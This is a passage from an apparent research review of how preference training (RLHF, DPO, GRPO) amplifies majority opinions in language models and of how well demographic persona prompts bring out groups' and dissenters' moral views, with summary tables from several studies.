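Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. Labellers disagree often enough to make this a concern. They cite earlier projects in which labellers disagreed with each other, or with the researchers, on 23% to 37% of comparisons.

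Their main result is that a perfect reward model would not solve the problem. The trained model reproduces the annotators' split only if β = 1 and the base model gives every valid response the same probability. The second condition never holds for a language model. If the base model favours one answer 80 to 20 and the annotators are evenly divided, training at β = 1 leaves the model at 80 to 20. If the base model gives an answer almost no probability and the annotators are divided, the answer will still have almost no probability after training. Stopping training early helps somewhat, but the target is still wrong.

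When β is above 1, it adds the amplification shown in the table. At β = 10, a preference held by more than 70% of annotators becomes a preference of more than 99% in the model. Xiao and colleagues concede that the choice of β is not purely a source of bias, because reward models often overfit their training comparisons and β can then help correct the scale of the rewards.

Their evidence from real models is harder to apply to opinions. They sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared how likely each starting model was to write one response rather than the other. These relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were far more even. But they suspect that length explains much of this, since every extra token lowers the probability of a response. A moral position can also be worded in many ways, and its share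 of the model's answers is the total across all those wordings, so the experiment is better evidence of collapse among particular wordings than among positions.

### Training on known mixtures of opinion

Researchers need to know how large an imbalance of opinion was in the data to find out what training does to it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* controls the imbalance directly. The researchers used three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants and everybody else. For each pair, they took OpinionQA questions on which the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. They rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each and kept the other half out of training. Then they built 11 mixtures for each pair, varying the share of examples with the first group's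 answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The answers are mostly opinions on public issues, and few are moral judgments.

They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then added DPO, some group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some both, in either order. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt (eight here), and training moves it towards those that score above the group's average. The earlier stages used balanced data so that only the final stage introduced the imbalance.

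The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, excluding answers that match neither group. Amplification is how much further this score is from 50% than the first group's share of the training data. For example, when 60% of the fine-tuning data was Democratic, a Llama model gave the Democratic answer 72% of the time. After DPO on data with 70% graduate answers, another gave the graduate answer 97% of the time.

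The table shows the paper's amplification figures, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. Given the mixtures used, the average could not have exceeded 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
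| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, amplification averages about 12 points over all paths and appears in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. On the other questions, the models still leaned towards the group that dominated the data, but less than the data did.

Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. A model that learned a 60/40 mixture perfectly would put 60% of its probability on the majority answer to every question. But the agreement score counts only the most likely answer, so this model would score 100%. When the researchers recalculated using the full probabilities, amplification fell on all five paths, most for fine-tuning alone, but didn't disappear. Anyone who runs a model so that it always gives its most likely answer will still see the larger effect.

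The GRPO results don't fit the simple theory. These runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the optimum was to give the majority answer every time, yet the two training paths that ended in GRPO amplified the majority least. The researchers suggest that once nearly all eight answers agree, their rewards hardly differ and GRPO has little to learn from. DPO makes the model confident, which would explain why GRPO after DPO changed so little. The formula gives the optimum, but a training run may stop far short of it.

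In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering, which made the effect milder. Their agreement scores roughly followed the mixture in the data instead of overshooting it, though they still learned to favour the side that the data favoured. They were also almost certain of each answer by the time they had finished reasoning, so the closer match across many questions did not mean that they gave a mixture of answers to any one question.

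Amplification also persisted in most of the robustness checks, including those with new random seeds, with five times as much general question-answering data mixed in, and with models that had already been through post-training. But reversing the order of the answer options mostly reversed the effect, so that more Democratic training data made the answers more Republican. The models had evidently learned largely to prefer high or low option numbers. The study is good evidence that training exaggerates regularities in its data, but weaker evidence that the models took on a group's outlook, and it can't show how they would discuss the same issues in their own words.

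### Which later training reverses a preference

If post-training has given a model a lean, developers may want to remove it with further training. The same researchers fine-tuned 11 Llama models on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, then fine-tuned each one further with every possible mixture. The table shows how much opposing data it took to bring the two most extreme models back to rough balance.

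| Further training | Model first trained only on Republican answers | Model first trained only on Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning | 50% Democratic | 50% Republican |
| DPO | 70% Democratic | 60% to 70% Republican |
| GRPO | not reached, even at 100% | 80% Republican |

A second round of fine-tuning overwrote the first, regardless of the starting point. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing examples to shift the model, and balanced data barely changed it. GRPO did not shift the Republican model at all.

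GRPO failed to bring back minority answers because it can reward only answers that the model writes. An answer with a probability of 0.17%, as in the worked example, appears in only about 1.3% of batches of eight, and the other batches give GRPO no minority answer to reinforce. Training may therefore fail to recover a minority answer even when the formula gives it a nonzero probability.

Combining DPO and GRPO made a lean even harder to correct. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models did not reach balance under any final mixture. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. Fine-tuning followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified new imbalances least but preserved old ones most, so a developer who looked only at amplification would choose the sequence that is hardest to correct later.

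Some of these reversals were easy to undo. For some Llama models that had started out Republican and become Democratic after DPO, the researchers halved the change that DPO had made to the parameters. On 94% of the questions where the model had sided with Democrats, its answer went back to the Republican one. After a second round of fine-tuning, the figure was 38%. Some return is unsurprising, since halving the change partly undoes it, but DPO seems to have moved these models only just past the point where their answers switched parties.

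They also tried to push the finished Llama models towards the other group's answers with prompts and a small amount of further fine-tuning. Prompts that mentioned the opposing answer, sometimes as the choice of most people or of researchers, flipped 4% of answers on average. Prompts that told the model to output the opposing option flipped 15%. Fine-tuning on only 40 examples, taken from different questions, flipped 37%. By the standard in the first section, this would suggest that the view was already in the model, but 40 examples might be enough to teach a model to prefer option numbers at the other end of the scale. The failure of the prompts is also weak evidence that the view was absent, since these models' only post-training was in answering survey questions.

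### Passing a lean on to another model

Developers often fine-tune a new model on text written by an older one, a practice called distillation. They did this for Olmo 3's Think lineage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests whether distillation can pass on a lean when the text has nothing to do with opinions. Pairs of Llama models with opposite leans answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections, covering commonsense puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then trained three smaller models on the answers.

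The smaller student models picked up a little of their teachers' lean. The teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 62.8 points on covered questions, and their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The students' difference was in the expected direction for every training path, pair of groups, student model and collection of questions. Part of it may again come from a habit of choosing certain option numbers, because teachers in a pair sometimes chose "1" at very different rates on the commonsense puzzles, which have numbered options. But the effect also appeared with lettered options and free-form mathematics, where that explanation fits less well. An effect of a few points will rarely decide whether a minority view survives, but a developer who filters opinions out of the training data can't assume that the remaining data is neutral.

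### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Reward models may also have leanings of their own. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven openly available reward models on OpinionQA questions. Reward models score answers rather than write them, so Elle had each model score every option, then converted the scores into percentages with the Bradley-Terry model's exponential formula. The resulting opinion distribution can be compared with each demographic group's.

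The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People on low incomes also ranked well, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked badly. The models differed considerably in how well they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups was mostly similar across models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67 across all groups, 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and only 0.30 for ethnicity.

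This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's post-trained models, and looks more like their results for base models. One possible reason is that developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may inherit some of that model's opinions. Another is that the alignment score favours evenly spread answers. If the reward models scored the options similarly, the groups with the most evenly divided opinions would get the highest alignment scores. Either way, the study doesn't show that reward models push assistants towards the opinions of less educated Southerners.

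Elle argues that the consistent order should worry developers, since any two reward models that rank responses the same way will produce the same trained model. That is true only when there is no penalty. With a penalty, the ranking determines which answer gains and the size of the gap determines how much, so the majority answer gains more from a 70/30 split than from a 51/49 split.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models with the same three kinds of prompt that Santurkar and colleagues used on language models. The prompts had almost no effect, with effect sizes from 0.064 to 0.148, and most models matched the target group better without them. On a separate test of stereotypes, steering made two of the five models tested more likely to prefer the stereotyped sentence.

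The experiments don't establish why steering failed, but the way developers train reward models suggests an explanation. Annotators usually compare two responses to a prompt that contains nothing about who is asking. A reward model trained on thousands of these comparisons learns how much people in general like a response, but gets little training in scoring the same response high for one person and low for another.

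If that is right, it undermines one of the hopeful implications of the formula. A prompt that asks for a minority answer can make that answer gain only if the reward model rewards following the prompt. If the reward model scores the majority answer highest whatever the prompt, it will train the assistant away from the minority answer even when the prompt asks for it. How far this applies today is uncertain, because Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, from reward models that were mostly released in 2023, and some of them were very small.

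### Narrowing on purpose

Developers use post-training to narrow what a model says. Dierking and colleagues grant that the aim is to make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. A base model that insults people in one reply out of ten may reflect the internet accurately, but nobody wants it as an assistant. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the same applies to a model that repeats common misconceptions.

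A varied default also has limited value for minorities. Somebody who thinks eating meat is wrong gains little from an assistant that suggests a vegetarian dinner to a random 4% of its users. They are better off with one that suggests ordinary recipes until it learns their views, and then adapts. Dierking and colleagues give nearly the same example, of a user who turns out to be vegan, and accept a narrow default as a fallback as long as context can override it. This is a good defence of narrow defaults, but it holds only if the model can still take the minority view.

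The defence is weaker for questions on which people reasonably disagree, because training works the same way on them as on other questions. Annotators might split 55 to 45 both over a common misconception and over whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life. In each case the reward gap is 0.20, and a model that starts evenly split ends at 88 to 12 with β = 10. That is too little narrowing for the misconception and arguably too much for the moral question.

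A stronger penalty would limit how much training amplifies small majorities while still suppressing answers that nearly all annotators reject. At β = 2, a 55/45 split grows only to 60/40, while an answer that 95% of annotators reject falls from 50% to 0.3%. Dierking and colleagues object that a stronger penalty also gives up some of the improvement developers wanted, such as the removal of rambling or unhelpful replies that annotators reject by smaller margins.

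It would also not help the rarest moral views. If annotators were typical Americans and chose by their own opinions, about 96% of them would reject the answer that eating meat is wrong. At β = 2, the probability of that answer would fall from 50% to under 0.2%. This is slightly lower than the probability of the answer that 95% rejected, whether they rejected it as abusive, false or merely unusual.

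## How well does a demographic persona bring out a group's opinions?

Most attempts to get a minority view out of a language model begin by describing someone who might hold it. The description works by conditioning: changing the earlier text changes the probabilities of the words that follow. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model given "Can you come" assigns a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas". Changing "come" to "eat" reverses this.

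A persona does the same to opinions. In a simplified picture, a base model is a mixture of the kinds of writer in its training text:

P(answer | description) = Σ P(answer | writer) · P(writer | description)

A demographic persona makes a model more likely to express the opinions of writers whose text contains that description, but those writers may not be typical of the group. Suppose 60% of a group's members accept some behaviour, but only a tenth of members ever mention belonging to the group, and 90% of that tenth accept it. Given the persona, a base model that has learned this text perfectly will answer "acceptable" about 90% of the time.

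An interview transcript suits a base model because people write such transcripts. Grief-Albert and colleagues end theirs just after the participant's name, and the model continues from there. A post-trained model usually gets an instruction instead. In one prompt, for example, Liu and colleagues ask the model to "simulate an answer from" the group and to reply with a single character. The most likely reply is then whatever post-training has taught the assistant to produce when asked to play such a person. Sometimes the assistant doesn't take the part at all. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that post-trained models answer "Tell me about yourself" by describing an AI, even when the request comes as raw text to continue.

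### The main forms of persona prompt

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers that simulate people with language models. Thirty told the model directly that it was the person, 14 described the person in the third person, and only four used an interview. Other researchers give the model much more information about the person. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, use whole life stories, and Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, add the person's answers to earlier questions. The samples below come from these studies, and some samples are shortened.

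| Form | Sample prompt, before the survey question |
|---|---|
| Direct role | "You are a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S." |
| Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S." |
| Interview | A transcript in which the interviewer asks about politics and the participant replies "I am a Democrat" |
| Listed attributes | "Age: 30-49", "Political ideology: Conservative", "Religion: Roman Catholic" |
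| Name | "You are a person named Ms. Garcia who lives in the U.S." |
| Life story | Several paragraphs of memoir, including "I am from the backwoods of this country" |
| Earlier answers | A statement that the person owns a gun mainly for sport shooting, before a question about gun safety courses |

Researchers often combine these forms, for instance by putting a name into an interview. Earlier answers can come from one person, as in Hwang and colleagues' prompts, or from a whole group, as when Meister and colleagues supplied answer percentages.

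### Silicon sampling

Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling", in which a model answers a survey once for each real respondent, using a short first-person description of that respondent. The method tries to correct for the fact that internet writers are not a representative sample of the public. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the estimated share is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

The researchers take P(B), the mix of backstories, from a representative national survey. The model supplies only P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a backstory, so the estimate is only as good as the model's predictions of votes from backstories.

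"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3, a base model, by giving it backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. The backstories covered up to ten traits, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. The tetrachoric correlation between simulated and real votes, a measure designed for pairs of yes-or-no answers, was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the last of these elections. In another experiment, the model listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of the model's lists and 61.7% of the lists that people had actually written.

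Party and ideology probably account for much of the success in predicting votes, since a backstory that contains "I am a strong Republican" almost states how the person voted. Simulated and real votes matched for 97% of strong partisans, but for only 53% of independents in 2020, with a correlation of 0.02.

*Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that an accurate overall result is weak evidence that personas bring out each group's opinions. The researchers invented respondents for GPT-3.5 by drawing each trait separately from the population's figures, which breaks the links between traits and can produce many unlikely people. In ten runs, these respondents gave Joe Biden between 56.6% and 58.0% of the 2020 vote, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents. Using the real respondents' combinations of traits gave a less accurate result, 55.6%.

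The invented respondents did much worse on ten questions about policy and society than on the election. Their average KL divergence from the real answers was 0.25 for White respondents, 0.55 for Democrats, 0.58 for independents and 0.63 for Black respondents, compared with about 0.0004 for the election. On gay marriage, the question closest to a moral judgment, it was 0.21 for White respondents and 1.10 for Black respondents.

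Newer models still have this problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight questions on environmental and birth-rate policy, each with two possible positions. Support for a position among GPT-6-sol's personas differed from support in the matching national survey groups by 29 percentage points on average. The researchers also compared which of two groups supported a position more. The personas matched the direction of the survey difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Many of the survey differences were small enough to be sampling noise, but among the 39 that exceeded five points, the personas matched 14 and reversed 19. None of the other five models got the direction right in a majority of the comparisons either.

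Results were better in a test on American opinions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found that post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got the direction of group differences right 57% to 70% of the time. Two random halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time, so the differences were real and the models got many of them wrong.

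Base models scored 54% to 70%, so post-training can't be the main cause of these errors. Overconfidence can't be the main cause either. Zhou and colleagues made the models' probabilities less extreme with a temperature setting fitted to human answers, which largely removed the effect of overconfidence. But this adjustment never changes which of two groups the model rates as more likely to give an answer, so a model that ranked the groups in the wrong order before the adjustment still did so afterwards.

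### Does the wording of the persona matter?

Lutz and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of prompt forms. They crossed three ways of taking on a role (direct, third person and interview) with three ways of signalling race and gender (a plain label, listed attributes and a name), and wrote two versions of each of the nine combinations. They tested these prompts on five post-trained models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, using 15 groups that combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. The models wrote a self-description and a social media bio for each persona. For eight of the groups, they also answered 100 OpinionQA questions, which mostly concern opinions, not moral judgments.

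For the two writing tasks, the researchers counted "marked" words, which a model uses significantly more often for one group than for White people or for men. In the self-descriptions, "resilience" was common for Black personas, "heritage" for Asian personas and "faith" for Middle Eastern personas. The researchers also measured how much the texts for each group varied in meaning.

Interviews and names produced the fewest marked words in all five models, and usually the most varied texts. The plain label did worst, sometimes by a wide margin. When the prompt told the 32B OLMo model to think of a Hispanic person, 99% of its self-descriptions were not in English, even though the whole prompt was. With the interview format, all of them were in English.

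Nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas did worst in the writing tasks, with more marked words and less variety. The ranking was different on the OpinionQA survey, which has no data on nonbinary or Middle Eastern respondents. Among the remaining groups, Black personas came closest to the group's real opinions and White personas were furthest from them. A model can evidently write stereotyped self-descriptions for a group and still give fairly accurate survey answers for it.

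The choice of form made less difference to survey answers. For the best model, the average Wasserstein distance from human opinion was about 0.12 when an interview stated the person's race and gender, and 0.14 for the other forms. Random answers scored 0.25.

The best model was the 7B OLMo, one of the two smallest. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers. In 88% of cases, the large Llama model put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option. That option was often the one most of the group chose, so the model often captured the majority opinion but gave almost no probability to the others.

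Lutz and colleagues assume that self-descriptions shouldn't differ much by race or gender, so a low count of marked words shows less stereotyping but not necessarily a more accurate portrait. They also removed replies in which the model refused or answered as an AI. Interviews made such replies more common, and for some combinations of prompt and group, this filter left none of Gemma's replies. Prompting with names has limits too. The models took some surnames common among Black Americans to belong to people in France, and a surname doesn't indicate that somebody is a Jehovah's Witness or objects to eating meat.

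### Does more detail help?

Moon and colleagues tested whether a fuller description gives a more faithful persona, using about 10,000 life stories that base models had written in response to "Tell me about yourself". They gave each story's narrator a demographic questionnaire, matched the narrators to real survey respondents with similar traits, and added those traits to the story. The model then answered six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys, with its earlier answers still in its context. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

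| | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Life stories did better than short biographies in four of the six comparisons. The paper's headline improvement of up to 18% matches the gap between well-matched stories and randomly assigned ones. With Llama, life stories improved results by 3% to 11% over short biographies. The stories also worked better for people under 50 (a distance of 0.200) than for those aged 65 and over (0.303).

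With the post-trained GPT-6-sol, personas with a full narrative were no more accurate than those with only four demographic traits. Jang and colleagues measured an average gap from the Korean surveys of 41 points with no persona, 39 with a generic Korean citizen, 30 with the four traits and 31 with the full narrative. The narrative still changed some answers a great deal. On a question about climate technology, 51% of the public chose the first position, compared with 76% of personas with only demographic traits and 12% of those with full narratives. Two personas of the same sex, age, education and region also agreed far too often. On the original questionnaire, they picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people who shared those traits.

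Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (June 2026). They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about taste and attitudes. The researchers averaged the model's final-layer activations over each persona's answers and measured how far apart these averages were.

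| | Age and gender | + education | + decision style | + background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 |

In the post-trained Qwen model, the average distance fell by 59%. Longer prompts don't explain the drop, because lengthening the description of the same traits from 12 tokens to more than 2,000 produced no steady decline. Rewording the descriptions also made little difference. The researchers conclude that the traits interfere with one another inside the model.

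Zhou and colleagues found that stating a single trait inside a full profile changed base models' answers only 2% to 10% as much as stating it alone. Some weakening is reasonable, because a person's income is less useful for predicting their opinions once you know their education and job. But if a view depends on one trait, such as membership of a small church, a long profile could nearly eliminate that trait's effect.

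Some of this contraction, though, may be exaggeration disappearing rather than a loss. The post-trained models' personas start much further apart than the base models' personas and finish at about the same distance as them. Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that post-trained models roughly double the differences between groups when the persona has only one trait. Distances between activations can't be used to confirm this explanation, because they don't measure whether the personas' opinions are right.

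To compare personas with people, Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked pairs of groups that disagree strongly, each group defined by up to four traits. They then checked whether the pairs that disagree most among people also disagree most when the model takes on their personas. One of their sources was the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, so these results concern moral judgments. They measured the match as a correlation, where 1 would mean that the model's disagreements rise and fall exactly in line with the human ones.

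| | OpinionQA | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | −0.26 | −0.30 |

The correlations are weak or negative throughout, and lower for moral judgments than for opinions in every model. On a third task, judging how much people would like a website, GPT-4o scored −0.37. These figures probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because choosing only pairs that disagree strongly leaves less variation among the pairs, which tends to weaken a correlation. The two Llama scores on OpinionQA are identical to four decimal places, which may be a copying error. Still, a model that captured group disagreement well would be unlikely to produce so many negative correlations.

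The choice of traits mattered more than their number. In the smaller Qwen model, gender combined with religiosity did fairly well on moral dilemmas, while political orientation combined with income did badly. Making a persona's description 1,200 to 1,500 tokens longer without adding traits hardly changed how closely the persona matched human moral judgments.

### A missing view or a poor cue?

A demographic persona may fail because the model hasn't learned the group's views or because the label doesn't elicit them. A better prompt can fix only the second problem.

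Demographic labels are probably poor cues to a person's opinions. Hwang and colleagues found only moderate agreement between people who shared all eight demographic traits they examined. When they had text-davinci-003 predict individual people's answers, it was right 43% of the time with no persona, 47% with demographics and ideology, and 52% with eight of the person's most relevant earlier answers and no demographics. Combining all of this information gave 54%. The model's parameters were the same each time, so it already had what it needed to make the better predictions, and the label had failed to bring it out.

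Results for individuals don't quite settle how well a persona represents a group. No description of a group can identify which of its members dissent, so a demographic label will predict individuals poorly. That limit doesn't explain errors in a group's overall percentages, or a reversal of the difference between two groups. A person's earlier answers also give the model information that it couldn't have had otherwise, and it may just extend the pattern to similar questions.

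The argument that models lack these groups' views rests on how persistent the errors are. Base and post-trained models get the direction wrong at similar rates, and the errors persist with softer probabilities, different answer formats and full narratives. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that steering prompts helped most groups by about the same small amount. But nearly all of these prompts contain a demographic label, so the labels could equally explain why they fail.

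A better test would keep the model fixed and replace the label with cues that don't mention the group or the answer. Mormons and Southern Baptists, for example, would give similar answers about gambling and sex outside marriage, but only Mormons generally avoid coffee. A researcher could give the model a Mormon's answers about gambling and sex, along with details of daily life that suggest the religion without naming it, and then ask about coffee. If the cues produce an objection to coffee and the label doesn't, the model has the view and the label failed to bring it out. Extending the pattern of conservative answers wouldn't produce that objection, because the pattern fits a Baptist just as well. If neither the cues nor the label produces the objection, but the same method does bring out distinctively Baptist views, the model more likely lacks the Mormon view.

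Existing studies have run similar tests, but not this one. Moon and colleagues attach demographic traits to every life story, so their results can't separate the effect of the story from that of the label. Hwang and colleagues tested earlier answers on their own, but those answers were on the same topic as the question, and the study scored individuals, not groups.

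## Can a prompt bring out a moral view that is unusual for its group?

A demographic label is a weak cue to most people's opinions, and it is misleading for a dissenter because it points to the answer that the rest of the group gives. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate activist who wants strict limits on emissions but opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the stability of the electricity grid. Suppose she also objects on moral grounds, because closing coal plants before anything can replace them would cause power cuts, which do the most harm to people who are poor or ill.

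Suppose 10% of climate activists oppose closing coal plants, compared with 40% of the public. A prompt that says only "you are a climate activist" should bring out opposition to closure one time in ten at best. Adding that the activist has campaigned against power cuts might help. If such campaigning is four times as common among activists who oppose closure as among those who support it, this detail multiplies the odds of opposition by four.

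| Prompt | Opposition without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 40% | 73% |
| "Climate activist", accurate model | 10% | 31% |
| "Climate activist", model that exaggerates the group's view | 1% | 4% |

A hint that would otherwise make her view the clear majority among the model's answers leaves it in the minority when the prompt also labels her an activist. If the model exaggerates how much activists agree, the hint has almost no effect.

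Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer a short proof of why a model might exaggerate. Suppose that a share p of the group holds the majority view, that the model gives this view with probability q, and that training rewards the model whenever its answer matches that of a random member. The chance of a match is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The more often a model gives a group's majority view, the more likely it is to match a randomly chosen member, so the best strategy for matching is to give that view every time. If 90% of the activists favour closure, a model that reproduced their 90/10 split would match a random activist 82% of the time, while one that always favoured closure would match 90% of the time.

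Li and colleagues apply this argument to next-word prediction, but that training scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, not on matches. The average score is highest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares, so a perfectly trained base model would keep the 10%. The argument fits post-training better, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that most of the dissent disappears at that stage.

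Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 395 personas that combined sex, race, education and religion, and asked each what the law on abortion should be. For 80% of the personas, GPT-4 put more than 95% of its probability on one answer. Only 40% of the matching groups in a 2020 American survey agreed that strongly. Even that figure is probably too high, because the survey had about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per group on average, and small groups can easily agree by chance.

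Adding a single label to the persona could also change the result. When the personas included sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice, as about half of the real respondents did. When they also included a religion (or the lack of one), its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger.

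Labels don't always affect a model's answers this strongly. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight post-trained models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them rate 131 moral scenarios. The persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. The study has no human ratings of these scenarios, so the right figure is unknown. But a model given a long profile of the activist may well express neither her group's view nor her own.

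### Stating the unusual view outright

An obvious way to elicit a dissenting view is to state it in the prompt. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested this on the models of the time. They took 60 stances from Pew surveys and paired each with two opposite groups: liberals and conservatives, Black and White people, or men and women. They called a persona congruous if being in the group makes survey respondents more likely to hold the stance, and incongruous if it makes them less likely. A liberal who supports higher military spending is incongruous. Such people are common, since 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

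Seven post-trained models wrote statements that each persona would agree with and others would not. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposing stances each statement supported, and its judgments closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. Steerability is the percentage of statements that supported the stance in the prompt.

| Topic | Stance only, no group | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
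|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, steerability was 9.7 points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. When the prompt named no group (first column), the models wrote in favour of these political stances about 92% of the time. Adding a group that usually disagrees lowered this by 16 points, even though the prompt still stated the view. The models would therefore express the activist's view more often if the prompt didn't say she was an activist.

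The penalty varied by model. GPT-3.5 followed the stance almost perfectly on race and gender, but its score on politics fell from 100% to 83.5%. The smallest model without preference training had its politics score fall from 90.0% to 63.8%, not far above the 50% that statements with no consistent stance would score.

Training on human preferences helped models follow the prompt. Among models built on Llama 2, average steerability was 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 87.8% with DPO and 90.3% with RLHF. The gains were largest for stances that liberals and women tend to hold. However, the models' statements also became more alike. In the cleanest comparison, between two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, semantic diversity fell from 0.522 to 0.431 after DPO. GPT-3.5 was the most steerable model and had by far the lowest diversity, at 0.186. Such a model would reliably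 write that the activist opposes closing coal plants, but would tend to give the same argument each time.

These models date from 2023. Newer ones follow instructions much better, so the loss of steerability is probably smaller in them. There is less reason to think the loss of variety has shrunk, because Karouzos and colleagues still found much of that variety missing in Olmo 3.

A model's default survey answer is a very poor guide to which views it can write up when asked. For each topic, Liu and colleagues compared the side a model chose on the original multiple-choice question with the side it was easier to steer towards in writing. The two matched 51.5% of the time, about as often as they would by chance.

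### QuirkyMind

Chu and colleagues tried to make models better at playing people like the activist. They call a person's answer incongruous if people with the same background rarely give it. In their data they use a looser test, which counts any answer other than the group's most common one. By that test, 61% of their 9,106 examples are incongruous. The share can be this high because, when a question has several options, the most common answer may be one that only a third of the group chose. Many of the answers counted as incongruous are therefore not rare.

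Their system, QuirkyMind, leaves the language model's own parameters alone and trains small additions to it. Training has three stages:

1. A separate program condenses the person's background and the question into a list of numbers, and a small network turns the list into 32 artificial tokens that go into the model's input.
2. The model works through the person's answers to other survey questions. Training pulls its internal state towards the answer the person really gave and away from the other options, then adjusts the artificial tokens to make that answer more likely.
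3. A small set of extra parameters adapts the model to the final task, such as choosing an option.

QuirkyMind thus combines prompting, examples and fine-tuning, so its results don't show what a prompt can do alone. The test used Pew surveys on seven topics, with 12 questions each, and mostly concerned opinions, not moral judgments. The data was split by person, so the people in the test set were not in the training set, but the questions probably were. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B chose the person's real answer.

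| Topic | Background only | QuirkyMind |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 25.8% | 33.9% |
| Science | 31.4% | 33.1% |
| Religion | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Politics | 13.8% | 48.4% |
| Methodology | 27.4% | 49.1% |
| Journalism | 24.5% | 40.0% |
| Global | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Average | 28.8% | 40.7% |

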